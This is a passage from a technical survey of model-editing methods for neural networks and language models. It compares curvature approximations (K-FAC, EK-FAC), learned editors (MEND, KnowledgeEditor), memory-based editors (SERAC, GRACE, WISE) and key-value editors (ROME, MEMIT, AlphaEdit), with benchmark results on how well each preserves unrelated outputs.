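The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and sets every other entry to zero, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does. It doesn't account for weight changes that cancel each other. In the network f(x) = a·b·x with a = 100 and b = 1, raising a to 101 and lowering b to 0.99 changes the output at x = 1 by only 0.01. The diagonal version squares and adds the separate effects, a rise of 1 from a and a fall of 1 from b, so it predicts a squared change of 2 instead of 0.0001. A limit based on it would block many harmless combinations of weight changes.

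Martens and Grosse's K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps many of these interactions. A layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W to get s = Wa. For one input, the gradient for the weight connecting aⱼ to sᵢ is aⱼdᵢ, where dᵢ is the gradient with respect to sᵢ. The exact entry of G for this weight and the one connecting aₗ to sₖ is therefore the average E[aⱼaₗdᵢdₖ]. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages, E[aⱼaₗ] · E[dᵢdₖ].

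The program then needs only two matrices for each layer, A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations and S = E[ddᵀ] for the gradients. The common version of K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, so inverting the approximate G requires inverting only each layer's A and S. If Q is the layer's part of g, arranged in the same shape as W, the natural-gradient step is S⁻¹QA⁻¹.

Splitting the average would be exact if activations and gradients varied independently, but they generally don't. Suppose a weight's activation and gradient are both 1 on a tenth of the inputs and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature for that weight is 0.1, but K-FAC gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the weight look ten times safer to change than it is. Martens and Grosse thought their approximation was unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions, but they found it fairly accurate in practice.

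EK-FAC corrects this kind of error with another pass over the data. It keeps K-FAC's directions, which are the eigenvectors of its approximate matrix, but measures the curvature along each one directly. In the example, this would restore the value of 0.1. EK-FAC can't correct the directions themselves if K-FAC gets them wrong.

K-FAC takes more memory per weight when a layer is far from square. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it stores 17 million numbers for 4 million weights. For layers of a fixed shape, memory grows in proportion to model size. McKinney and colleagues found that the time to fit EK-FAC also grew roughly in proportion to model size, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as already standard in work on influence functions, and uses EK-FAC to approximate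 it.

### Testing the approximations

Hong and colleagues measured how much error each simplification adds, using networks small enough for an exact calculation and trained on 1,617 digit images of 8 by 8 pixels. In an eight-layer network, ignoring interactions between layers accounted for 7 to 13% of the total error, depending on the length of training. K-FAC's wrong curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects, accounted for 41 to 60%. More accurate matrices also predicted the effects of retraining better. However, when Ikram and colleagues compared projections in a small image classifier, both K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to the full Gauss-Newton matrix.

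Evidence from language models is more limited. McKinney and colleagues tried to make a version of Phi-1.5, already fine-tuned on questions about fictitious authors, forget a tenth of those authors in a single step. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly. For a given KL divergence on the retained questions, both brought the model much closer to a retrained one than the diagonal version did. Fitting EK-FAC on all the retained data took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, though K-FAC was faster. This comparison is unfavorable to EK-FAC because the fine-tuning set was small, and repeating a full pretraining run would take far longer.

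In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested the matrix for a different purpose, training language models of up to 150 million parameters in fewer steps. They took Gauss-Newton steps without storing G or using K-FAC. Reaching a chosen loss took 54 updates with the full matrix, 78 with a version that ignored interactions between layers, and 292 with SOAP, an existing optimizer whose layer-by-layer approximation takes less computation. This suggests that a better matrix for each layer would bring most of the full matrix's benefit. However, the experiment measured training speed, and an approximation good enough for fast training might still miss a direction that matters for retained outputs.

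The layer-by-layer version also needed smaller steps to remain stable. It calculates each layer's change as if the others would stay fixed, but then changes all the layers at once. An editor that uses K-FAC on several layers has the same problem.

### Where the quadratic picture breaks

Even with an exact G, the quadratic formula is reliable only for small changes, because KL is not quadratic in the logits. When an edit took the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), the forward KL was 0.38 nats, but the formula gives 1.00. For the opposite change, the true value is 0.12 and the formula gives 0.03. The second error is more dangerous because the formula understates the KL by a factor of about four when a rare token suddenly becomes much more likely.

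The network's outputs may also change nonlinearly with the weights. For f(x) = a·b·x at (a, b) = (100, 1), G is flat in the direction (100, −1). The linear approximation predicts that moving half that step, to (150, 0.5), leaves the output at x = 1 unchanged, but the output falls from 100 to 75. Moving to (50, 2) preserves the output, but the approximation predicts a rise of 50.

This matters more for larger edits. Bae and colleagues found that the error from linearizing the network was small when they removed one training example but rose sharply as they removed more. The error was also smaller in wider networks. In training experiments by Abreu and colleagues, using the exact loss instead of a quadratic approximation made little difference to the results, but both versions linearized the network.

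A developer can reduce these errors by taking several short steps and recalculating G after each. McKinney and colleagues recalculate G this way when they take more than one step. Measuring D directly at the end shows whether the limit held on the inputs tested.

Dhawan and colleagues (2023) suspected that quadratic penalties did poorly in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, because they linearize the whole network in its weights. Their method linearizes only the activation functions. For ReLUs, this assumes that each input switches on the same units as it did in the old network. Products of weights from different layers stay intact, so the method calculates 50 × 2 correctly in the example above. It goes wrong when a weight change switches units on or off.

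The method estimated the true distance more accurately than full linearization, and its advantage grew with depth. When a network learned two one-dimensional curves in turn, it forgot the first with full linearization but retained both with the method. On standard image tasks, the difference was smaller. With stored examples and a KL penalty on Split CIFAR100, average accuracy was less than a point higher than with full linearization, although accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 0.73 points instead of 2.03.

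A better approximation of G made a larger difference on one of these benchmarks, Split MNIST. A Kronecker-factored penalty reached an average accuracy of 80.56%, about 17 points above EWC's diagonal penalty. Full linearization with stored examples reached 99.50%, so linearizing the network can't explain most of the quadratic penalties' failure there. Much of it probably came from compressing G or from relying on a summary instead of examples. Dhawan and colleagues tested only fully connected and convolutional networks and left editing and unlearning to later work.

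## Editing with output penalties and with separate memories

A natural-gradient step solves for the best weight change each time someone makes an edit. Several early editors for large networks instead learned how to edit in advance, by training on many practice edits with a penalty for changing the network's outputs on other inputs. That penalty applies only during training, so nothing measures D for the weight change when a user makes a real edit. The user relies on the edit being similar to the practice ones.

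### Training a network to be editable

Editable Training, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, prepares the network itself before anyone edits it. Each training step includes a practice edit, such as one image paired with a random label. The program applies up to ten steps of gradient descent to the current weights θ until the network gives that label, then computes the loss

L(θ) = L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · E[KL(original ‖ edited)].

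L_base is the ordinary training loss. L_edit is above zero if the ten steps failed to produce the new label, and the last term averages the KL divergence over ordinary inputs. Each gradient step is differentiable, so the program can compute how a change in θ would affect the edit's outcome. It adjusts θ so that later edits succeed with less change to the outputs on ordinary inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the best editor for an ordinary ResNet-18 changed the test error by 1.77 percentage points per edit. Editable Training reduced this to 0.86 points and left the initial error almost the same, at 6.31%. Raising c_loc tenfold reduced the change to 0.65 points but raised the initial error to 7.19%. An EWC penalty on the ordinary network, which needs no special training, reduced the change to 1.24 points, more than half of the improvement from 1.77 to 0.86.

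Editable Training's gains on ImageNet depended on adding a layer. When Sinitsin and colleagues edited an existing part of a pretrained ResNet-18, the change was 3.78 points with Editable Training and 3.89 without it. When they added a layer, the change was 0.57 points with Editable Training and 2.80 when they trained the same layer only to reproduce the original outputs.

The choice of practice edits also mattered. In a test that corrected 1,000 unusually hard photographs, training with random labels gave a change of 0.314 points, compared with 0.146 for training with labels that resembled the network's real mistakes.

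Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and it changes the model even if nobody edits it. Mitchell and colleagues could not run the method on models with 2.7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory.

### Limiting weights or limiting outputs

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) edited existing language models without preparing them first. They wanted to minimise the loss on the new facts without letting the average loss on all other facts rise by more than δ. Checking the other facts throughout training required too much computation, so they instead limited how far each weight could move.

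Zhu and colleagues tested the weight limit on BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model they had fine-tuned to recall facts, which it did with 50.50% accuracy. After unrestricted training of its last block on 32 changed facts, the model got 82.50% of those facts right but only 1.12% of the others. With the weight limit, it got 77.84% of the changed facts and 43.40% of the others right. The limit was much less effective for 512 changed facts, where accuracy on the others fell to 14.71%. Zhu and colleagues did use the model's outputs to set the limit, since they chose it by trying several values and measuring accuracy on both groups of facts.

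*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) introduces KnowledgeEditor, which directly limits how much a model's outputs change. KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a network that calculates weights for another network. It takes a question, the current answer, the desired answer and the gradient for the desired answer. For each weight matrix, it rescales the gradient, adds a correction and returns the result as a weight change.

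During training, KnowledgeEditor minimises the loss on the new answer while keeping the total forward KL on other inputs below a margin m. It enforces this limit with an adjustable penalty and estimates the KL from a sample. The margin starts loose, and KnowledgeEditor multiplies it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of validation edits succeed.

De Cao and colleagues also trained the same editor with a limit on the Euclidean length of the weight change. The table gives their results for a BERT model that classifies claims as true or false.

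| Method | Edits that succeeded | Rephrasings that changed too | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 42.24% | 99.44% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 95.58% | 86.95% |
| Zhu and colleagues' weight limit, all layers | 100% | 83.30% | 94.07% |
| KnowledgeEditor with weight limit | 99.10% | 99.01% | 45.10% |
| KnowledgeEditor with KL limit | 98.80% | 82.69% | 98.14% |
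| KnowledgeEditor with KL limit, trained on rephrasings | 98.50% | 95.25% | 98.55% |

De Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between 45% and 98% to limiting outputs rather than weights. But keeping 45% of true-or-false predictions is no better than chance, which suggests that the weight limit was far too loose. Zhu and colleagues' weight limit is a fairer comparison. The share of predictions it kept was only four points lower than with the KL limit, and its success on rephrasings was about the same.

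The advantage of the KL limit was clearer in question answering. KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 94.65% of edits and left 98.73% of other predictions unchanged, compared with 80.65% and 95.56% for the method of Zhu and colleagues.

### MEND and the rank-one gradient

KnowledgeEditor didn't scale to large models, succeeding on at most 4% of edits when Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters. Their own editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), also turns a gradient into a weight change, but uses the gradient's structure to keep the editing network small.

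As in K-FAC, let a be the activations entering a layer and d the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. For one token, the gradient for the layer's weight matrix W is daᵀ, which has rank one because every row is a multiple of a. If the layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this gradient has 100 million entries, but the 20,000 numbers in a and d determine all of them. A linear network that took the full gradient as input and returned two vectors the size of a and d would need 2 trillion weights.

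MEND's small network takes a and d and returns two new vectors, ã and d̃. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − α · d̃ãᵀ,

where α is a learned step size. For text with several tokens, MEND transforms each token's vectors separately and adds the resulting weight changes.

The training loss has two terms. The first is 0.1 times the negative log-probability that the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question. The second is the forward KL divergence on a randomly chosen input, which is very likely unrelated to the edit. Training adjusts only the editing network, so the original model doesn't change until someone makes an edit.

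Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with ordinary fine-tuning, with and without a KL penalty. In the table, success is the average accuracy on edited passages and shortened versions of them. Damage is the rise in perplexity on other text, where perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text.

| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B): success | GPT-Neo: damage | GPT-J (6B): success | GPT-J: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
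| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 | 80% | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 40% | 0.026 | 36% | 0.109 |
| MEND | 81% | 0.057 | 88% | 0.031 |

The KL penalty reduced damage to both models but also made edits less successful, and the tradeoff was particularly poor on GPT-J. Penalizing changes to other outputs does not help an edit carry over to different wordings, while MEND's first loss term trains for this directly, which probably explains much of its advantage. On question answering with an 11-billion-parameter model, the three methods were much closer, with success rates of 85 to 89% and almost no loss of accuracy.

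MEND has trouble with multiple edits. When it applied 125 at once to a 139-million-parameter model, its success rate was 67%, compared with 98% for a single edit. It does even worse when edits are made one after another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tested MEND on LLaMA-2-7B and found that reliability fell from 0.95 after one edit to 0.26 after ten, and that both reliability and locality were zero after 100. This is probably because MEND learns to transform gradients from the original model, and each edit makes the model less like the original.

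Even a single edit can wrongly change a model's answers to related questions. After MEND changed a model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice-president. The KL term gives little protection against this because random unrelated inputs rarely include a question so close to the edit.

### Newer learned editors and preference losses

Wang and colleagues object that learned editors need training edits from the right domain, and that nobody can predict which edits a deployed model will need. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) presents a later learned editor. Like MEND, it trains a separate network with a KL locality term on unrelated inputs, but it uses reverse KL rather than forward KL. The network generates a new internal representation for an entity, such as a person or country, and substitutes it while the model runs, leaving the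 model's weights unchanged.

In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) trained a network that takes another network's weights as input and returns edited weights in a single pass. The training loss is D + λr, where r measures how far the edited network is from meeting a requirement, such as making similar error rates across demographic groups. For ρ, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric, and because it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), a complete change of answer on a few inputs adds less to the average than it could with KL. They tested the method only on small fully connected networks, and none of their requirements involved changing facts.

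Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, protect general behaviour without comparing the edited model to the original. Their editor, GLIME, makes edits one at a time and trains on three things at once: the new fact, a few earlier edits, and pairs of responses to unrelated prompts. In each pair, one response y⁺ is better than the other, y⁻. The loss for a prompt u is

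−log σ(log p(y⁺|u) − log p(y⁻|u)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they fall from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.002 and 0.001, the loss stays the same, even though the model is now ten times less likely to give either response. GLIME also removes the part of each gradient that overlaps with the directions of earlier edits, but this protects those edits rather than the model's original outputs.

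GLIME's results are consistent with this. Jung and colleagues used GLIME to edit facts from the MQuAKE dataset into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then let the model generate answers freely. The edited model answered 80.0% of rephrased questions correctly, compared with 51.4% under the next best editor, AlphaEdit, which confines weight changes to a null space. GLIME's locality was only 37.9%. On the ZSRE dataset, its locality was 13.3%, below AlphaEdit's 18.7%.

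### Keeping edits outside the original weights

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and add a component that overrides the model's output for certain inputs. If the component doesn't activate on an input, the output stays the same. Function-space distance then depends on how many reference inputs activate the component by mistake and how much their outputs change. Because the distance is an average over reference inputs, it can be small even when a few outputs change a lot.

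*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which stores each edit as text. For every new input, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, often smaller model receives the input and the corresponding edit and generates the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. The classifier and the second model train separately, on examples inside and outside the scope of practice edits. Because SERAC adds edits to a list, making them one by one gives the same result as making them all together.

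GRACE, by Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, works inside the original model and needs no practice edits. At a chosen layer, it stores three things for an edit:

- a key, which is the activation that enters the layer when the model processes the edited input;
- a value, which is a replacement for the layer's output, trained until the model gives the new answer;
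- a radius around the key.

If a later input produces an activation within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. When a new edit falls close to an old key, GRACE enlarges the old radius if the two edits have the same answer. If the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius to half the distance between the two keys and gives the new key the same radius. A developer can undo an edit by deleting its entry.

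WISE, from Wang and colleagues, copies one weight matrix W in a middle-to-late layer and edits only the copy, W′. For an input with activations a at that layer, it calculates

‖a(W′ − W)‖,

which is the size of the change that the edited matrix would make to the layer's output. WISE uses the copy if this number exceeds the smallest value among the edits themselves, and the original matrix otherwise. An extra training loss pushes the number up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones.

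Editors can also place new facts in the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes editing in which a retriever adds example statements to the user's question. Freezing the weights doesn't by itself ensure locality, because the added text can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

These components make the model slower and larger, though usually not by much.

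| Editor and model | Effect on running time | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC, 770M question-answering model | 6% slower for unmatched inputs, 64% less time for matched ones | 17% more memory |
| SERAC, 110M fact-checking model | 2.7 times as long | 2.7 times the memory |
| GRACE, 60M question-answering model | 1.32 times as long with about 4,500 entries | 0.35% more numbers for 1,000 edits |
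| WISE, LLaMA-2-7B | 3% slower with one copy, 7% with several after 3,000 edits | 0.64% more parameters with one copy |

SERAC's relative memory overhead is highest for small models because the classifier and second model are then about as large as the original. Each stored edit adds only about 3 kilobytes.

### When the wrong inputs match

Mitchell and colleagues measured how often SERAC's classifier made the right choice with ten stored edits.

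| Type of input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the edit, simple rephrasing | 98.5% | 90.9% (both types together) |
| Covered by the edit, but requires inference | 85.5% | |
| Unrelated to the edit | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Similar to the edit but not covered by it | 96.7% | 70.6% |

In one example, an edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence but doesn't cover a similar question about USS Sumner. Sending such a question to the second model usually produces a wrong answer, because that model got only 4.2% of them right. Fact-checking is harder because claims may differ by a single number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. Unwanted changes fell from 24.7% with a classifier that summarised the edit and the claim separately to 7.4% with one that read them together.

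False matches also become more likely as more edits are stored. Suppose an unrelated input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given edit, and these chances are independent. About 0.1% of unrelated inputs would then match at least one of ten edits, rising to 26% with 3,000 edits. SERAC showed almost no decline with 75 edits, but that is too few to show whether false matches become a problem with thousands.

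GRACE can fail by matching too many inputs or too few. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to correct a classifier of US Supreme Court documents, whose categories had changed over the years. After 381 edits, accuracy on the earlier documents had fallen from 99% to 81%. Since GRACE changes nothing outside its radii, at least 18% of those documents must have matched a stored edit and received a wrong label. A smaller radius reduces these errors but also prevents edits from applying to rephrased inputs. When Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B with GRACE, locality was 1.00 and reliability was 0.93, but generality was 0.08.

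WISE did better on the same test, with a reliability of 0.77, a generality of 0.72 and a locality of 1.00. Without the extra loss that trains its matching rule, reliability was 0.84 but locality fell to 0.72. After 3,000 edits spread over several copies, WISE averaged 0.73 across the three measures. Supplying the correct copy each time raised the average to 0.82. Locality was 1.00 in both cases, so bad matching lowered scores only on the edited questions and their rephrasings.

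Those locality scores come from unrelated questions, which are the easiest for a matching rule to reject. Jung and colleagues found much lower locality on MQuAKE with free generation, 12.1% for WISE and 71.4% for GRACE. The two groups used different models, questions and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from matching errors. GRACE also did worse on the edits themselves under free generation. It gave the new answer to only 3.5% of edited questions when the model had to generate the whole answer, compared with 31.0% when the scoring program supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step.

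## Editing one layer while preserving its stored associations

GRACE and WISE keep new facts separate from a layer's original weights, so they need a rule for when to use those facts. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need no such rule because they write new facts into the original weights. They treat the layer as a memory that already holds many associations and use a formula to find a weight change that adds new associations while disturbing the existing ones as little as possible.

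### Keys and values

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents each token with a list of numbers called the hidden state. Attention layers add information from other tokens to it, and feed-forward layers process each token's hidden state separately and add the result to it. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into activations k. The second, W, turns k into the layer's output, v = Wk.

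*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats k as a key and v as the value that W stores for it. When a model processes "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" represents the subject. The value contains facts about the subject, such as its location in Seattle. Attention layers later carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

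ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs a key and a new value for each fact. To change the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME runs the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the activations at the last token. The words before the name affect these activations, so ROME averages over several short random openings to get the key k∗.

ROME finds the new value v∗ by replacing the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector, leaving the weights unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model answers "Paris". A KL penalty, with the edited model's distribution as the first argument, limits changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2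 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### The least disturbing change

ROME now needs a weight change Δ such that (W + Δ)k∗ = v∗. Writing r for the required change in output, v∗ − Wk∗, this means Δk∗ = r. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs on ordinary keys. For an ordinary key k, the output changes by Δk, and the mean squared change is

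E‖Δk‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = E[kkᵀ]

and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. C is the second moment of the keys, which records how strongly ordinary text activates each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from every kind of token in Wikipedia articles.

At the minimum, no adjustment to Δ that keeps Δk∗ = r can reduce the disturbance any further. This requires ΔC = Λk∗ᵀ for some vector Λ, so Δ = Λk∗ᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by k∗ gives r = Λ · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), and solving for Λ gives ROME's update:

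Δ = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The disturbance from this update is ‖r‖² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), which *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves is the lowest possible. The denominator is large for keys that point in directions ordinary text rarely uses, so editing these keys causes the least disturbance.

With C = diag(1, 0.01), ROME's update is the natural-gradient step from the earlier two-weight example. The key (1, 1) has a denominator of 101, so changing its output by 1 causes a disturbance of 1/101. The key (1, 0) lies entirely along the direction where ordinary keys are largest on average, so its denominator is only 1 and the same change causes 101 times as much disturbance.

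### One layer's output as a stand-in

This limit applies to one layer's output, as a proxy for the model's output. In K-FAC's step, S⁻¹QA⁻¹, A is the same matrix as ROME's C, but ROME has no equivalent of S, which measures how strongly each of the layer's outputs affects the final predictions. ROME therefore treats a change that doesn't affect the predictions as just as harmful as an equally large one that changes the model's answer.

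The average change in a layer's outputs doesn't determine how much the model's predictions change, unless the outputs stay exactly the same. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both use this average as a proxy for the change in predictions.

ROME worked well for single edits. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that they built for the purpose. In the scores below, reliability and generality are the shares of prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Locality is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

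| Editor, GPT-2 XL | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with a weight-limited form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

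### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this approach to large batches of facts. Their editor, MEMIT, puts the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and the changes they require in a matrix R. It then minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + μ · E‖Δk‖².

The first term is the total error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance on ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

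Δ = RK₁ᵀ(μC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

μ is typically 15,000, as if the layer already held 15,000 ordinary associations that each counted as much as a new one. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the edited layer to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts some error in order to disturb the stored associations less.

MEMIT also spreads the required change across several layers (six in GPT-J), starting with the earliest. In GPT-J, the first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the activations after editing each layer, so later edits account for earlier ones.

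After MEMIT inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, reliability was 98.9% and generality was 88.6%, but locality had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, inserting the same facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Its scores had begun to fall by the 32nd edit.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT has to trade accuracy on new facts against preservation of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the tradeoff by confining the edit to the null space of the preserved keys. Let K₀ hold the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the directions those keys occupy, and their eigenvalues, which measure how much the keys use each direction. It then builds a matrix P that keeps only the directions with eigenvalues near zero. If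 those eigenvalues were exactly zero, any change of the form ΔP would satisfy

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the layer would give the same outputs as before on all the preserved keys. The objective then needs no preservation term, and the update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit also tries to protect, and the identity matrix I discourages large weight changes. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so the program calculates it only once. (CrispEdit also uses a projection, but chooses its directions by their effect on the model's final outputs.)

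Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into three models, in batches of 100.

| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8B) | None | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% |
| | MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% |
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 16.22% | 18.56% | 83.11% |
| | MEMIT | 98.55% | 95.50% | 63.64% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75% | 96.38% | 75.48% |
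| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | None | 22.23% | 24.34% | 78.53% |
| | MEMIT | 94.70% | 85.82% | 60.50% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.50% | 93.95% | 66.39% |

AlphaEdit also maintained LLaMA3's scores on six general language tests through 3,000 edits. With the other editors, those scores were approaching zero by 2,000.

Still, LLaMA3's locality fell by more than 21 points, which couldn't happen if the guarantee covered the test questions. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces the problem to the null space itself. In practice, K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero. Each key in LLaMA3 has 14,336 activations, and 100,000 such keys will normally span the whole space. The exact null space then contains only the zero matrix, and an editor confined to it couldn't edit anything. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues of up to 0.01 as zero, so each edit slightly changes the outputs it is supposed to preserve.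 *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also notes that AlphaEdit's guarantee requires an exact null space.

### How much of an edit takes effect

Unlike ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't force the layer to produce the new value exactly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, found a formula for how much of the intended change takes effect. For a single fact with key k, the layer's output changes by

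Δk = E/(1 + E) · r.

Here, E is a single number, which they call editability, rather than an average. For MEMIT, E = kᵀC⁻¹k/μ.

To derive this, let f be the fraction of r that takes effect. MEMIT's formula gives f = kᵀq, where q solves (μC + kkᵀ)q = k. Because kᵀq = f, this equation rearranges to q = (1 − f)C⁻¹k/μ. Multiplying both sides by kᵀ gives f = (1 − f)E, so f = E/(1 + E).

With C = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = 10, the key (1, 1) has E = 10.1 and gets 91% of its intended change, while the key (1, 0) has E = 0.1 and gets 9%. Both edits disturb ordinary outputs by about 0.008 times the squared size of the intended change, but the first achieves about ten times as much of that change.

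For AlphaEdit, E = kᵀPk/μ. A key that lies entirely in the directions P removes has E = 0, so the edit has no effect. ManiEdit criticises null-space projection for this reason, arguing that it leaves too little room for edits.

Liu and colleagues measured E for 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 and GPT-J, using the same μ for all of them. Edits with low E usually failed but hardly affected unrelated answers, while edits with high E usually succeeded but affected them more. Their editor, GEdit, therefore adjusts μ to give every edit the same E. If the target E is 2, every edit gets two-thirds of its intended change.

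In the example, this would require μ = 50.5 for the key (1, 1) and μ = 0.5 for the key (1, 0), giving disturbances of 0.0044 and 0.44 times the squared size of the intended change. Adjusting μ makes difficult edits succeed by allowing more damage, so it equalises success but does not limit output change.

### Why repeated edits add up to damage

Suppose one edit changes a layer's output on some ordinary key by 0.1, for a squared change of 0.01. If 100 such edits change the output in unrelated directions, the total squared change is about 1, but if they all change it in the same direction, the output moves by 10 and the squared change is 100. Edits that are harmless individually can therefore ruin a model if they change its outputs in similar directions.

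*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when ROME or MEMIT edited facts in GPT-J one at a time, locality fell steadily as edits accumulated, and the model forgot earlier edits. MEMIT caused about a third as much of this forgetting as ROME.

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) measures how the combined weight change in LLaMA-2 (7B) grows, using the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest length it can give an input of length 1. For MEMIT, this value was 7.46 after 10 edits, 23.39 after 100 and 935 after 200. For ROME, it rose from 7.25 after 10 edits to 57.61 after 200.

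The method introduced there, PRUNE, shrinks any singular value of the combined change that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, replacing the excess with the logarithm of the ratio between the two. If the original maximum were 10, for example, PRUNE with natural logarithms would reduce 935 to 10 + ln(935/10), or about 14.5. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2 performed nearly as well on general tasks with PRUNE as it had before editing, but without PRUNE its scores were close to zero.

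PRUNE limits the weights rather than the outputs. It can therefore restrict a large singular value that does no harm because ordinary keys never use its direction, while allowing many small ones that do harm in directions those keys use often. PRUNE also appears to stop helping as edits accumulate. In Fang and colleagues' test of 2,000 edits on LLaMA3, its reliability was 68.25% and its locality was 49.82%, about the same as MEMIT's.

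Another remedy is to treat the keys of earlier edits like ordinary keys. In MEMIT, this means adding kkᵀ to μC for each earlier key, which penalizes new edits for reusing those keys' directions. Liu, Liu and Li prove that this makes the combined weight change smaller, provided the edits don't partly cancel one another. The proof helps explain why protecting earlier edits also preserves general abilities. Liu, Liu and Li also tried doubling μ and protecting random keys instead. Both reduced the growth in weights somewhat, but made edits less successful.

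This protection isn't enough for AlphaEdit, whose edits still slightly change the layer's outputs on preserved keys. These changes also accumulate. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit often changed those outputs more than MEMIT did. BetaEdit adds MEMIT's preservation term back into AlphaEdit's objective to penalise these changes. It also recalculates the projection P about every 1,000 edits to exclude directions that earlier edits have used.

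Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit by making 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, one at a time. They used a stricter score that counts an answer only if the model ranks it above all others.

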